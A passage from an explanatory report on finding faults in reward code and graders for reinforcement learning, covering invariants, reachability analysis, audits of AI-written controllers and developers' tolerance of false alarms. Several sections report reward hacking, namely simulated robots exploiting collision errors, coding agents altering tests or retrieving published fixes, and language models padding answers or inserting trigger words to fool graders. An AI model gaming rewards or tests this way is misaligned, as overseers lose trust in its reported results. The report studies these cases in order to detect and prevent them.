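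With the engine setting k = 0.2, the overlap can reach 0.12 after one step, 0.216 after two and 0.293 after three. The robot is then 0.007 from the goal and its reward is about 21 before the effort penalty, so the warning was correct. With k = 0.5, the overlap never exceeds 0.15 and the reward never exceeds 7.67, so the same line of reward code is harmless.

### Why training finds engine faults

In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot arm to insert pegs into holes with about half a millimetre of clearance. They write that false overlaps between objects are unavoidable in simulators with many contacts, especially at real-time speed, and that an agent can exploit inaccurate collisions to raise its reward. *Factory* (2022), which describes the simulation methods they built on, calls this a common experience among simulator developers.

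Training makes rare faults common. An overlap between bodies that random actions produce once in 10,000 steps would occur about 4,000 times in a run of 41 million steps. If the overlap brings a higher reward, training makes the actions that led to it more likely. Rewards for closeness add to the problem because they are highest where bodies touch, which is also where collision errors occur.

Tang and colleagues measured the deepest overlap in each episode from 1,000 points on or inside the peg, and used it in two training rules. They ignored any episode with an overlap of more than 1 mm, and multiplied the return of every other episode by 1 − tanh(depth/ε), where ε is a constant, so deeper overlaps earned less. In 5,000 test trials per method, the success rate with both rules was between 84.9% and 87.6%, depending on how much overlap they allowed in a successful insertion. With one rule or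 neither, it never exceeded 40%. The other methods did badly even when every insertion counted as a success, whatever its overlap, so the two rules together seem to have made the task easier to learn as well as discouraging overlap.

The second rule works only when returns are positive. If a task gives only penalties, its returns are negative, and multiplying a negative return by a number below 1 raises it, so the agent would gain from deeper overlap.

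### Assumptions and invariants

The easiest way to bound the reachable states is to write down an assumption, such as d ≥ 0.3. It is safer to assume less than one believes, because d ≥ 0.1 is still enough to prove the bound and stays valid for overlaps of up to 0.2. The reward passes 10 only when d is below 1/30, so if the training code checks that d ≥ 0.1, it will flag a deep overlap before the reward gets that high.

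An inductive invariant can replace the assumption with a proof. It is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave, so the system stays inside it forever. For the engine with k = 0.5, "the overlap is at most 0.15" is such an invariant:

- At the start the bodies do not touch, so p = 0.
- If p ≤ 0.15 before a step, then afterwards p′ ≤ 0.5 × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15.

The distance therefore never falls below 0.15, whatever the agent does and however long the episode lasts. For other values of k, the same argument limits the overlap to 0.15(1 − k)/k. The reward stays within 10 if k is at least 0.36.

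A true claim may still fail the second condition. For example, if a car follows another and always brakes in time, "the cars have not collided" is true at every moment. But the claim also allows a state in which the cars are half a metre apart and closing at 8 metres per second, and a tenth of a second later they have collided. The invariant has to include speed too, for example by requiring the gap to be longer than the following car's braking distance. A person or a search procedure has to find that extra requirement.

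### Computing the reachable states

Reachability analysis searches for an invariant automatically. It starts from the set of initial states, computes a set that covers every state reachable in one step, and repeats from that new set. If a new set lies inside the union of the earlier ones, that union is an invariant. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) explains that exact sets are intractable to compute for nonlinear systems under neural network control, so tools compute over-approximations. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that reachability is undecidable even when the controlled system is trivial, so no tool can succeed on every system.

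Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, applied the method to trained policies, including one for the two cars. The car in front moves at a constant 28 metres per second, and the policy speeds up or slows down the car behind at 1 metre per second squared. Interval boxes did not keep track of the gap between the cars, so the analysis raised a false alarm of a crash. Octagons did keep track of the gap, but both cars drive on forever, so no new set of states fell inside the earlier ones. The proof succeeded with a hand-designed shape that records the gap and the difference in speed but not absolute position.

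| System | State variables | Shape | Policies proved safe | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 2 | boxes | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Two cars | 6 | hand-designed | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Two cars, sensor error up to 0.05 | 6 | hand-designed | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
| Pole on a cart, steps of 0.001 s | 4 | hand-designed | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Pole on a cart, steps of 0.02 s | 4 | hand-designed | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

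Each analysis had 300 seconds, and a policy without a proof may still be safe. The printed starting values for the cars include a gap of 30 metres with the second car closing at 8 metres per second. Braking at 1 metre per second squared takes 32 metres, so no policy could prevent a crash from there. Either the printed values or the proofs must contain a mistake.

Each of these proofs also covers only one finished policy. The policy changes throughout training, so a reward designer needs a bound on the reward that covers every action the agent could take. If the analysis allows every action, it doesn't have to model a neural network, but the reachable set gets larger. For the two cars, the set would include crashes, because the agent is free to accelerate.

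Current tools still work on small systems and short periods. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe this year's competition for neural network controllers, with four tools and 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, a cart with a rotating arm has four state variables, each starting in an interval 0.1 wide, and must stay within limits for 20 seconds. A reward designer would want much wider starting ranges. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports results on systems with up to 72 dimensions, including robot manipulation. It relies on neural network models of the physics, so its guarantees apply to a simulator only as far as the network matches that simulator.

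### Environments with finitely many states

In a grid game, a program can list the reachable states exactly. It starts from the initial states, applies every action, and adds new states until none appear. The result holds for any policy. On a 10 × 10 grid, an agent and two movable objects have at most a million arrangements, but adding two more objects raises the limit to 10 billion.

If positions and speeds are continuous, the tool must first divide them into boxes. Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a pendulum and for a pole on a cart, with a 20% chance that each action would run twice. They then used the model checker PRISM to calculate upper limits on the probability of failure. The pendulum model had up to 225,000 states and took about 50 minutes to build and solve. Both models covered seven time steps, while a training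 episode could last 1,000.

### Running the environment's code on symbols

Ghaffari applied symbolic execution to the code that calculates the next state and the reward. The tool, SymPar, runs this code on a symbolic state with each action in turn, collects the path conditions, and divides the states into regions in which every state follows the same path under each action. The resulting table of regions was meant to be short enough for simple learning algorithms, but it also shows a reward designer every case that the code treats differently. For a simple maze, SymPar produced 33 regions whether the grid was 10 × 10 or 1,000 × 1,000. In a braking task, learning with its 81 regions succeeded in 89.1% of episodes, compared with 82.0% for a regular grid of 81 tiles.

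A second tool, SymSeed, solves each path condition for one concrete state, adds noise to it and starts training episodes there, so the agent reaches rare branches early. This improved all four learning algorithms tested, but starting a larger share of episodes this way did not consistently help more.

Both tools analyse a single step, so they can't show that the robot can reach a state where the reward is too high. Starting an episode in that state makes it reachable, so a designer who borrows SymSeed's method could create a fault that ordinary starts would never trigger. Analysing several steps in sequence would settle whether the robot can reach the state, but with four paths per step, ten steps have about a million paths. Ghaffari leaves multi-step analysis to future work and notes that SymPar does poorly on code with few branches, such as the cart-and-pole simulation, which branches only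 when an episode ends.

### Why contacts defeat these methods

According to Tang and colleagues, accurate simulation of complicated parts can require 1,000 to 10,000 contacts for each pair of bodies. At each contact, either there is a gap and no force, or the surfaces touch and can push on each other. The bouncing ball has one contact and so two cases per step, while a thousand contacts have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Symbolic execution would have to follow each combination separately. Reachability analysis could merge them into one set, but that set would probably be too loose to remove any false alarms.

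For contact-rich tasks, the remaining options are to write the assumptions by hand or to change the reward so that they are unnecessary, as the guard max(d, 0.05) does in the closeness term. The guard does not remove the incentive to exploit the engine, because a robot that forces its way into the post can still get 2 per step for closeness, while one that stops at the surface gets 0.33.

### Ranges taken from logged runs

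One shortcut is to run the simulator, record the smallest and largest value of each input, and declare those as the ranges. Suppose a batch of untrained robots never moves faster than 0.5, never raises its body above 0.7 and never comes within 4 units of the goal. Interval analysis then gives a largest reward of 1 + 0 + 0.025 = 1.025, far below the limit of 10.

The calculation is correct for those ranges, but training will produce a robot that leaves all three. Widening the ranges may not help enough. Doubling the limits on speed and height and halving the smallest distance still gives a calculated maximum of only 2 + 1 + 0.05 = 3.05. The error is systematic because training moves the policy towards higher rewards, and a faulty reward is highest in the states that the early logs lack. Logs from a fully trained policy are better, but they go out of date when the designer changes a weight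 and retrains.

Logs can, however, prove that a state is reachable. If one contains d = 0.02, the warning about that state is not a false alarm.

### Leaks in the environment and shortcuts in behaviour

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team, makes a similar distinction for coding agents whose reward depends on passing tests. Static-environment leakage refers to shortcuts present in the environment from the start, such as a repository history that includes the future fix, or test files that the agent can edit. Developers can look for these by inspecting the task before training. Policy-dependent shortcut access occurs when the agent seeks out an answer, for example by downloading the published fix. Because this depends on the agent's choices, securing the initial environment cannot remove it completely.

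The team deleted later commits from the repositories and switched off the network for tasks that didn't need it, then reviewed a model's training runs for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour.

| Behaviour | Type | Share of runs | Runs with this behaviour that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | environment | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | environment | 21.1% | 56.6% |
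| Choosing a patch by guessing how the grader works | environment | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the test setup | environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Altering tests or expected results | environment | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Searching outside sources for the fix | policy | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | policy | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Only the two policy-dependent behaviours were associated with an above-average pass rate. The correlations are weak, and agents may try shortcuts more often on tasks they find hard, so the table does not measure how much each shortcut helped.

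The team then trained with a monitor that checked each run's commands, network use and edits, and lowered the reward for known shortcuts. On average over three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%, so the total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. The team used the same monitor to classify the passes, so a shortcut it could not detect would have counted as a legitimate solution.

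After each stage of training, an AI reviewer examined new runs, and the team added any recurring shortcut to the monitor's list, because a stronger model may find shortcuts that did not appear in the first review.

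## Experiments on whether audits find faults and predict training failures

A designer who runs several tools on the same program needs to know how many faults they find together and whether a clean result means training will go well. Some researchers run a set of checks on many programs and count what each check finds. Others train models against graders with known faults and test whether an audit could have predicted the outcome.

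### An audit of 174 controllers

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) ran syntax checks, interval analysis, Z3 proofs and property tests on 174 AI-written Python programs. The checks took a median of 0.05 seconds per program. The programs are controllers for a simulated steel mill, not reward functions. The mill thins a hot slab over several passes, and before each pass the controller chooses how much to thin the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll.

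The controllers are still similar to reward code. Each is a short function that combines about ten simulator variables through arithmetic, thresholds and clamps. A language model wrote each one in a loop that scored every attempt in the simulator. The main difference for the tools is that a controller also reads a mask, an array that marks which actions are physically possible.

The syntax checks look for problems such as missing return statements, file access and unguarded divisions. Z3 then tries to prove 11 properties written for the task, and any property it can't settle is tested on 200 random inputs and 7 hand-picked ones.

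| Property | Proved | Refuted | Deferred to tests | Failed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never rolls the slab below its target thickness | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| never exceeds the mill's limit for one pass | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| never asks for a negative reduction | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a thicker slab gets at least as large a reduction | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| finer grain gets at least as long a wait | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
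| higher force never leads to faster rolling | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| the reduction responds to thickness | 0 | 0 | 174 | 0 |
| the wait responds to temperature or grain size | 0 | 0 | 174 | 26 |
| the speed responds to force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |
| small changes of input cause no jumps | 0 | 0 | 174 | 2 |

No controller failed the eleventh property, that the same input always gives the same output.

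Z3 proved the three properties for every controller, but these proofs are weak evidence about the controllers' code. The mask limits each reduction to the smallest of the mill's limit, 70% of the slab's thickness and the thickness still to remove. Z3 showed that any reduction within the mask meets the three properties, so the proof holds for every controller that obeys the mask, whatever the rest of its code does. A reward function that ends with a clamp to [−10, 10] would pass a bound check for the same reason.

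Z3 often could not settle properties that depended on the controller's own logic. Its translator can't handle array operations or calls to helper functions, and every controller used the mask array to choose its reduction. The tests then found 13 controllers that sometimes reduce a thicker slab by less than a thinner one, and 92 that never change speed in response to force or temperature. Those 92 resemble a reward term whose value doesn't depend on its input, such as the contact cost in Humanoid-v4, which was always zero.

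### Faults in the audit tool

At first, the audit wrongly reported 22 controllers as unsafe or out of range because its test inputs did not match the simulator. Some of the generated masks were one entry too short, which caused false reports for 11 controllers that read the last entry. The masks also allowed a wait and a speed of zero, which the simulator forbids. The other 11 controllers picked the smallest allowed value and so returned an illegal action.

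A fault in the Z3 translator was more dangerous because it produced false proofs. When the translator couldn't follow an assignment, it kept the variable's old value:

```python
reduction = 0
reduction = choose(mask)   # skipped, so reduction stays 0
```

Z3 then analyzed a reduction that was always 0. A constant never falls as the slab gets thicker, so Z3 "proved" for 63 controllers that a thicker slab gets at least as large a reduction. The same fault led it to refute the property for 45 others. The corrected translator marks such a variable as unknown, and Z3 now defers the property for all 174 controllers. The formula for the waiting-time property mistakenly compared an expression with itself instead of using the controller's output, so Z3 proved the property for all 174. With the corrected formula, Z3 proved it for 98.

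Siboni and colleagues found these faults by running the audit on a whole population and looking at the totals. A designer with one reward function can't do this, but can run the audit on a few programs written to break each property. If the tool reports a proof that one of these programs has the property it was written to break, the tool is faulty.

One of the 63 false proofs covered the controller with the highest score. With a target of 5 mm and a limit of 20 mm per pass, that controller removes 2.0 mm from a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm from a 7.05 mm slab. The property tests also missed this violation.

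### A stall that no property covered

If the thickness left to remove is within the largest reduction the mask allows, the best controller removes all of it in one last pass. Otherwise, it removes a share of the current thickness. In one scenario, the slab was 5.400015 mm thick and the target was 2 mm, which left 3.400015 mm to remove. The mask allowed only 3.4 mm, so the controller requested a 0.5 mm reduction instead of the last pass. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab did not change and the controller repeated the same request until the episode ended.

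The controller failed to finish 5 of 42 scenarios that differed from those used in the search. It never thinned a slab too much, so it met every safety property. Siboni and colleagues propose a property that would have exposed these failures: if at least 1 mm remains and the mask allows a 1 mm pass, the controller must remove at least 1 mm.

A correct audit over the audited range of 5 to 15 mm could have found the fault if somebody had written down the proposed property. Although the 2 mm target lies outside that range, the slab of 7.05 mm with a target of 5 mm lies inside it, and the controller's request for 0.7 mm there breaks the property.

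The list also left out forces, because its properties concern the chosen action and not the force it causes. As a result, the best controller exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times in 81 scenarios, compared with 4 times for a simple hand-written controller.

The study can't measure what share of all faults the audit finds, because nobody had a complete list of the faults in the 174 programs. The number of warnings was a poor guide to quality. Controllers with more warnings scored slightly higher (a rank correlation of 0.16), because the better controllers were longer and set off more of the syntax checks.

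### Do AI-written rewards get such audits?

Language models write reward functions in much the same way as these controllers. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describe how a system called Eureka does it:

1. A language model reads the environment's code and a description of the task, and writes several reward functions in Python.
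2. Eureka trains a policy with each of them.
3. It ranks the reward functions by how well their policies do on the environment's own measure of success.
4. The language model modifies the best one, and the cycle repeats.

According to the survey, the rewards that Eureka finds do better than human-written ones on most tasks in a large benchmark. Ranking rewards by how well the trained policies do on the task can catch faults that no check of the code would find. If a reward favours running in circles over reaching the goal, the trained policy does badly and the reward ranks lower. But judging each reward takes a training run, the environment needs a reliable measure of success, and the ranking gives no information about states that the run did not visit.

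The survey also covers other systems in which a language model writes code that judges a robot's behaviour. DrEureka adds safety instructions and varies the simulated physics to help the result work on real robots. Text2Reward relies on human feedback to improve the code. Code-as-Monitor, which writes programs that watch a robot for failures, tests that each program runs but not that it checks the right thing. According to the survey, none of these systems checks generated rewards with interval analysis, a solver or property tests.

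An audit that takes 0.05 seconds could discard broken reward candidates before Eureka trains policies with them. Siboni and colleagues suggest this kind of filtering for controllers but leave it to future work. For rewards, the designer would have to write the properties to check, and tensor code would need a translator that supports PyTorch.

Robotics also lacks measurements of what happens when a policy trains against a faulty judge. Wan and colleagues report that every agreement rate and every training gain they collected came from behaviour that nobody had optimised to fool the judge. They propose scoring a policy at the start and end of training, both with the judge it trained on and with a panel of judges it never saw:

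share of the gain that is real = (gain according to the panel) / (gain according to the training judge)

If the training judge's average score rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and the panel's rises from 0.4 to 0.5, only a fifth of the judge's gain is real.

### Training against graders of known quality

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap exactly for language models, using a task in which a program can calculate the true reward of every answer. In the task, a rule-based gate decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and whether the message contains credentials. A program can evaluate all 124,416 combinations of these features. The model sees the rules, one case and the gate's decision, and writes a short explanation of that decision.

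The true reward measures whether the explanation cites the right features. A set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same however the other features change, and it is a minimal reason if no smaller part of it is sufficient. Precision P is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall R is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation cites. The reward is

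2PR / (P + R)

minus penalties for excess length or for naming the wrong decision. In one case a model cited eight features, of which three mattered. Recall was 1 and precision 3/8, so the true reward was 0.55. A grader that checks only whether the cited set is sufficient gave the same explanation 1.00, since adding irrelevant features never makes a set insufficient.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model against this grader and others like it, for 150 steps each, and calculated the true reward throughout. They also audited each grader without any model. For 60 cases, they wrote six kinds of explanation whose true reward they knew, including a faithful one, one that cites every feature and one that states only the decision. They then measured each grader's selection error and signed gap. Selection error is how often the grader scores the worse of two explanations higher,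 counting ties as half. The signed gap is the grader's average score minus the average true reward, so it is positive when the grader scores too high.

| Grader | Selection error | Signed gap | Grader's reward at the end of training | True reward on new gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 0 | 0 | 0.932 | 0.838 |
| merges similar features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.961 | 0.844 |
| one rule of the gate missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.619 | 0.875 |
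| language model as judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| misreads 5% of features at random | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.814 | 0.821 |
| misreads 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.515 | 0.678 |
| misreads 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.456 | 0.641 |
| checks only the decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| checks recall but not precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| checks only sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 1.000 | 0.667 |

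The two reward columns come from different cases, so a small difference between them means little. Every run started from a model with a true reward of 0.731, and a second run with the exact grader reached 0.905.

The sufficiency and recall graders taught the model to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. The reported reward reached its maximum while the true reward fell, as in Ray's much smaller runs with planted faults. The grader that checked only the decision taught the model very little. The model learns from differences in reward among eight answers to the same case, but on 137 of 150 steps all eight got the same reward. The grader with a missing rule scored explanations far too low but mostly ranked them correctly, so training went well.

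The sufficiency grader and the one that misread 15% of features had similar selection errors and led to similar true rewards. But the reported reward was 1.000 for the first and 0.515 for the second, so the training curve would not show the damage done by the generous sufficiency grader.

### How well the prediction held up

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula to the first set of runs:

loss of true reward ≈ β · s · u

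Here s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps on which the answers to a case got different rewards. The constant β was 1.81 for generous graders and 0.77 for strict ones. For the sufficiency grader, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the measured loss was 0.204. But the researchers chose the constants after seeing these runs, and the audit figures in the formula were also measured after the runs. An earlier audit on a single gate had found similar selection errors for most graders.

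They then rewrote the training code for different software and hardware, added a second model, and wrote down their predictions before the new runs. Training against the sufficiency grader again ended below training against the exact one in all ten comparisons, and in seven of them the difference was more than twice its standard error. Generous graders again did more damage than strict ones with the same s · u, but the amount of damage did not match the earlier runs.

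| Grader | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| checks only sufficiency | 0.311 | 0.084 |
| checks only the decision | 0.389 | 0.033 |
| merges similar features | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| one rule of the gate missing | 0.051 | −0.004 |

Across the ten comparisons, the sufficiency grader caused a drop of between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. The researchers found that neither the size of the trained part of the network nor its numerical precision explained the difference. The audit therefore predicted the type of failure much better than its severity.

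An attempt to repeat the experiment on 14 real access policies produced similar audit figures, but the task was too easy to measure the graders' effects a second time. Even the exact grader gave all eight answers the same reward on 85 of 150 steps, and no grader's effect was distinguishable from noise. Many of the original results rest on one run each, and none of the experiments trained a model with more than 4 billion parameters.

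The audit requires the true reward of each test answer, and a designer who could calculate the true reward for every answer would train on it directly. In practice, the designer would write a few dozen answers and rank them by hand. Such an audit finds only the faults that those answers trigger. This audit found the fault in the sufficiency grader because someone had thought to include an explanation that cites everything.

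### Why the initial error rate can mislead

A simpler audit would measure, before training starts, how often a grader is wrong. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) shows that this error rate can poorly predict how training will go. The researchers trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct grader, the models improved from about 20% right to about 90%. The researchers then planted faults in the grader, one at a time.

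| Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|
| rejects some right answers at random, or rejects a common format | slower learning, similar final score |
| rejects every answer in English | a longer delay, then recovery |
| accepts answers close to the right one | progress stops early |
| accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | progress stops early |
| accepts any answer that contains "python" | score falls to nearly zero |

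When the grader rejected English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. The other inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

The two accepted words had opposite effects on the model's reasoning. Answers that began with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, while answers with "python" contained code and an invented output. Egashira and colleagues capture the difference by averaging the true advantage of the answers that contain the word, where

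advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of four answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A phrase that occurs only in the wrong answers therefore has an average advantage of −1. Phrases that were common at the start led to collapse if their average was negative, but only stopped progress if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative average disappeared.

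A grader that makes fewer mistakes can also produce a worse model. The researchers changed the grader that accepts answers close to the right one so that it accepted them on only one side, either above or below. This grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because it pushed them to overestimate or underestimate every sum. Forgetting `abs` in a tolerance check also creates a one-sided error.

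Moya and colleagues derive a condition that helps to explain these results. Write G for correct answers, H for wrong answers that the grader accepts and N for rejected ones, and let s with a subscript be the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the probability of that group fastest. The wrong share q of the accepted answers grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

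The first term is positive if learning to give correct answers rather than rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. If it is negative, the wrong share may shrink. The initial error share appears only in the second term, so two graders with the same q can lead to opposite results. The condition assumes idealised training and a grader that accepts every correct answer.

Occasionally using a correct grader helped, in line with Moya and colleagues' argument for audits. Using it on one step in ten mostly fixed the runs that had stopped improving, but the run with "python" needed it on every second step.

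### Test suites with natural faults

Planted faults may be easier to exploit than those in ordinary graders. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. A later project had added roughly 105 tests per task. Before training, Zhang drew 16 answers per task from the model and calculated the share of answers passing the original tests that failed the additional ones.

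This audit predicted on which tasks training would reward answers that fail the extra tests. The rank correlation between a task's audit score and the share of its rewarded answers that failed these tests was 0.80 for one model, and 0.81 and 0.70 for two others. On tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded answers failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

The weak tests did little harm to the final model, however. Zhang trained one set of models on the original tests and another on the extra tests, with five runs each. The second set scored 0.20 percentage points higher on new tasks. The upper confidence limit was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points Zhang had set beforehand as the largest acceptable loss. Reward was 8.37 points higher on the original tests. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps, so larger models or longer runs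 might behave differently.

The share of rewarded answers that failed the extra tests also stayed at about 15% throughout the main model's training. The untrained models already made most of the same errors, which suggests that training did not teach new ones.

The audit's accuracy depends on its extra tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded answers that failed the extra tests in the main experiment and found that about 48% were wrong. In other cases the tests rejected correct code or used inputs that the task did not allow. A low score can also be based on very few answers. For a few hard tasks the audit found no wrong answers, but only one to four of the 16 samples had passed the original tests.

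Zhang's result may differ from the other two because its exploits were less general. In the other two, citing every feature or writing "Certainly" earned reward on every question. In MBPP, each task accepted its own wrong programs, and in the largest group of such errors all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different, so the model had no single trick to learn. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A designer can look for general exploits before training by submitting the same answer to many questions that have different right answers. If the grader accepts it more than once, a model could learn to give that answer every time.

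## False alarms and what developers tolerate

A tool that finds faults helps only if the designer reads its warnings. The audit of 174 mill controllers wrongly flagged 22 because its test inputs did not match the simulator. A designer who saw several such reports in a row might stop reading them. Nobody seems to have measured how many false alarms reward designers will accept. The closest evidence comes from large firms that run static analysis, which examines code without executing it, on millions of lines written by thousands of programmers.

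### What firms count as a false alarm

The firms' limits on false alarms are hard to compare because they count different things. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) reports on Coverity, a commercial analyser that about 700 customers had licensed by the end of 2009. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes checks that most Google engineers use every day. Google calls a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it. This includes correct warnings that developers don't act on because they don't understand them, but excludes mistaken warnings that prompt them to tidy the code.

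*What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (Christakis and Bird, 2016) reports on a survey sent to 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers, 375 of whom answered. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (Souyris and Delmas) explains the rule at Airbus, which uses Astrée to prove that flight software has no run-time errors.

| Setting | What counts as a false alarm | Acceptable level |
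|---|---|---|
| Coverity | a warning about an error that is not real | below 20% of warnings for established checks; above 30% causes trouble |
| Google, during code review | a warning on which the developer takes no positive action | below 10% |
| Google, in the compiler | the same | none |
| Microsoft survey | a warning about a problem that does not occur in practice | 5% for nine developers in ten, 15% for 47% of them, 20% for 24% |
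| Facebook | Facebook tracks the share of warnings that developers act on instead | no stated limit |
| Airbus | a warning about an error that cannot occur | none left unexplained |

Sadowski and colleagues admit that the 10% limit was at first "somewhat arbitrary", though it seemed to suit developers and matched limits at other companies. Google monitors the rate through two buttons next to each warning. In January 2018, "Please fix" received more than 5,000 clicks a day from reviewers and "Not useful" received 250, about 5% of the total. If an analyser exceeds 10%, Google can switch it off until its authors improve it. A developer who ignores a warning clicks neither button, so the figure probably understates the false alarms as Google defines them.

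Bessey and colleagues report that when many of a tool's warnings are false, users start to label complicated but real errors as false too, which lowers their trust further. Even true warnings can start this cycle if users don't understand them. Coverity, where Bessey worked, therefore dropped some analyses that worked but were hard to explain, and for years it did not report concurrency errors.

One check at Google warned programmers when they passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, somebody reported the warning as wrong. It was correct every time, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and the programmers had used others. The complaints stopped when the team explained this in the message.

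Airbus counts the warnings that remain instead of measuring the percentage that are false, because in a program with no errors every warning is false, however good the tool is. For each warning, the engineers either make the analysis precise enough to remove it or prove by hand that the error is impossible in the program's real environment. Souyris and Delmas prefer a more precise analysis because checking by hand is slow and prone to mistakes, and a mistake would invalidate the proof.

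### What developers say and what they do

Facebook first ran its analyser Infer once a night on all the code of its Android app and assigned 20 to 30 of the findings to developers. The Infer team believed fewer than 20% of the warnings were false, but developers fixed almost none of them. The team then ran the same analysis on each code change and posted the findings as review comments, and developers fixed over 70% of the reported problems.

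The developers explained that reports about old code forced them to drop their current task and often went to someone who had nothing to do with the code. A comment during review reached the author while the change was still fresh in their mind. But the switch to review comments also limited Infer's reports to problems that the change had introduced, so the timing may not explain the whole difference. Either way, the tool's false alarm rate did not determine whether developers acted.

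Google's engineers also recognised more problems than they fixed. During one week in 2009, hundreds of them reviewed 3,954 warnings from the Java analyser FindBugs, filing bug reports for 44% but fixing only 16%. Many of the warnings were correct but concerned faults too minor to be worth fixing.

The Microsoft survey's results are also mixed. When Christakis and Bird asked developers to choose between fewer false alarms and fewer missed problems, 49.3% chose fewer false alarms and 50.7% chose fewer missed problems. But when the same developers ranked 15 common annoyances, too many false alarms came third and missed problems came fourteenth. Only 9% had ever stopped using analysers, and false alarms were not among their three main reasons. The most common reason was that their team no longer required the tool.

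The developers' priorities also didn't match the main cause of serious incidents. Christakis and Bird classified 256 serious incidents in Microsoft's online services and attributed 65% to reliability errors, which developers had ranked ninth among 13 kinds of problem they wanted tools to find.

Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers who had used such tools. All 20 considered the tools beneficial, but 19 complained that they couldn't understand the results well enough to act on them. Some said that false alarms and long lists of warnings would bother them less if the tools presented the output better. The interviews support the Coverity team's view that warnings need to include a clear explanation, but they did not measure what rate of false alarms developers tolerate.

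### Why rare faults make warnings unreliable

The Coverity and Google limits restrict the share of a tool's warnings that are false. That share is easily confused with the share of correct code that the tool wrongly flags. The relationship between the two rates depends on how many faults the code contains.

Take an invented collection of 1,000 reward terms, of which 50 are faulty. A tool catches 90% of the faulty terms and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones:

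- 0.9 × 50 = 45 real warnings
- 0.1 × 950 = 95 false alarms

The tool raises 140 warnings, and only 45 of them, or 32%, are real. It wrongly flags one correct term in ten, but two thirds of its warnings are false. If p is the share of terms that are faulty, c the share of faulty terms the tool catches and f the share of correct terms it flags, then

share of warnings that are false = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + cp)

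With the same tool, the result depends heavily on p:

| Faulty terms per 1,000 | Real warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 92% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |

The tool would meet Google's 10% limit on false alarms only if at least half of the terms were faulty. With 50 faulty terms, it would have to flag no more than about 1.2% of the correct terms to meet Coverity's 20% limit. The published defects in reward code don't show which row is closest to reality.

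Bessey and colleagues suggest that people dismiss a tool if roughly the first three warnings are false. With 50 faulty terms, about 31% of new users would see three false warnings first, compared with 0.1% if only a tenth of the warnings were false.

The tool also gets less useful as the team fixes what it finds. After the 45 repairs, a second run would repeat the 95 false alarms and miss the same five faults. To avoid repeating false alarms, Coverity stores each user's verdict and reapplies it when the same warning returns.

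The absence of a warning is more informative than a warning. Of the 860 terms without one, five (about 0.6%) are faulty, compared with 5% of all terms before the check.

### Language models that write checks or sort warnings

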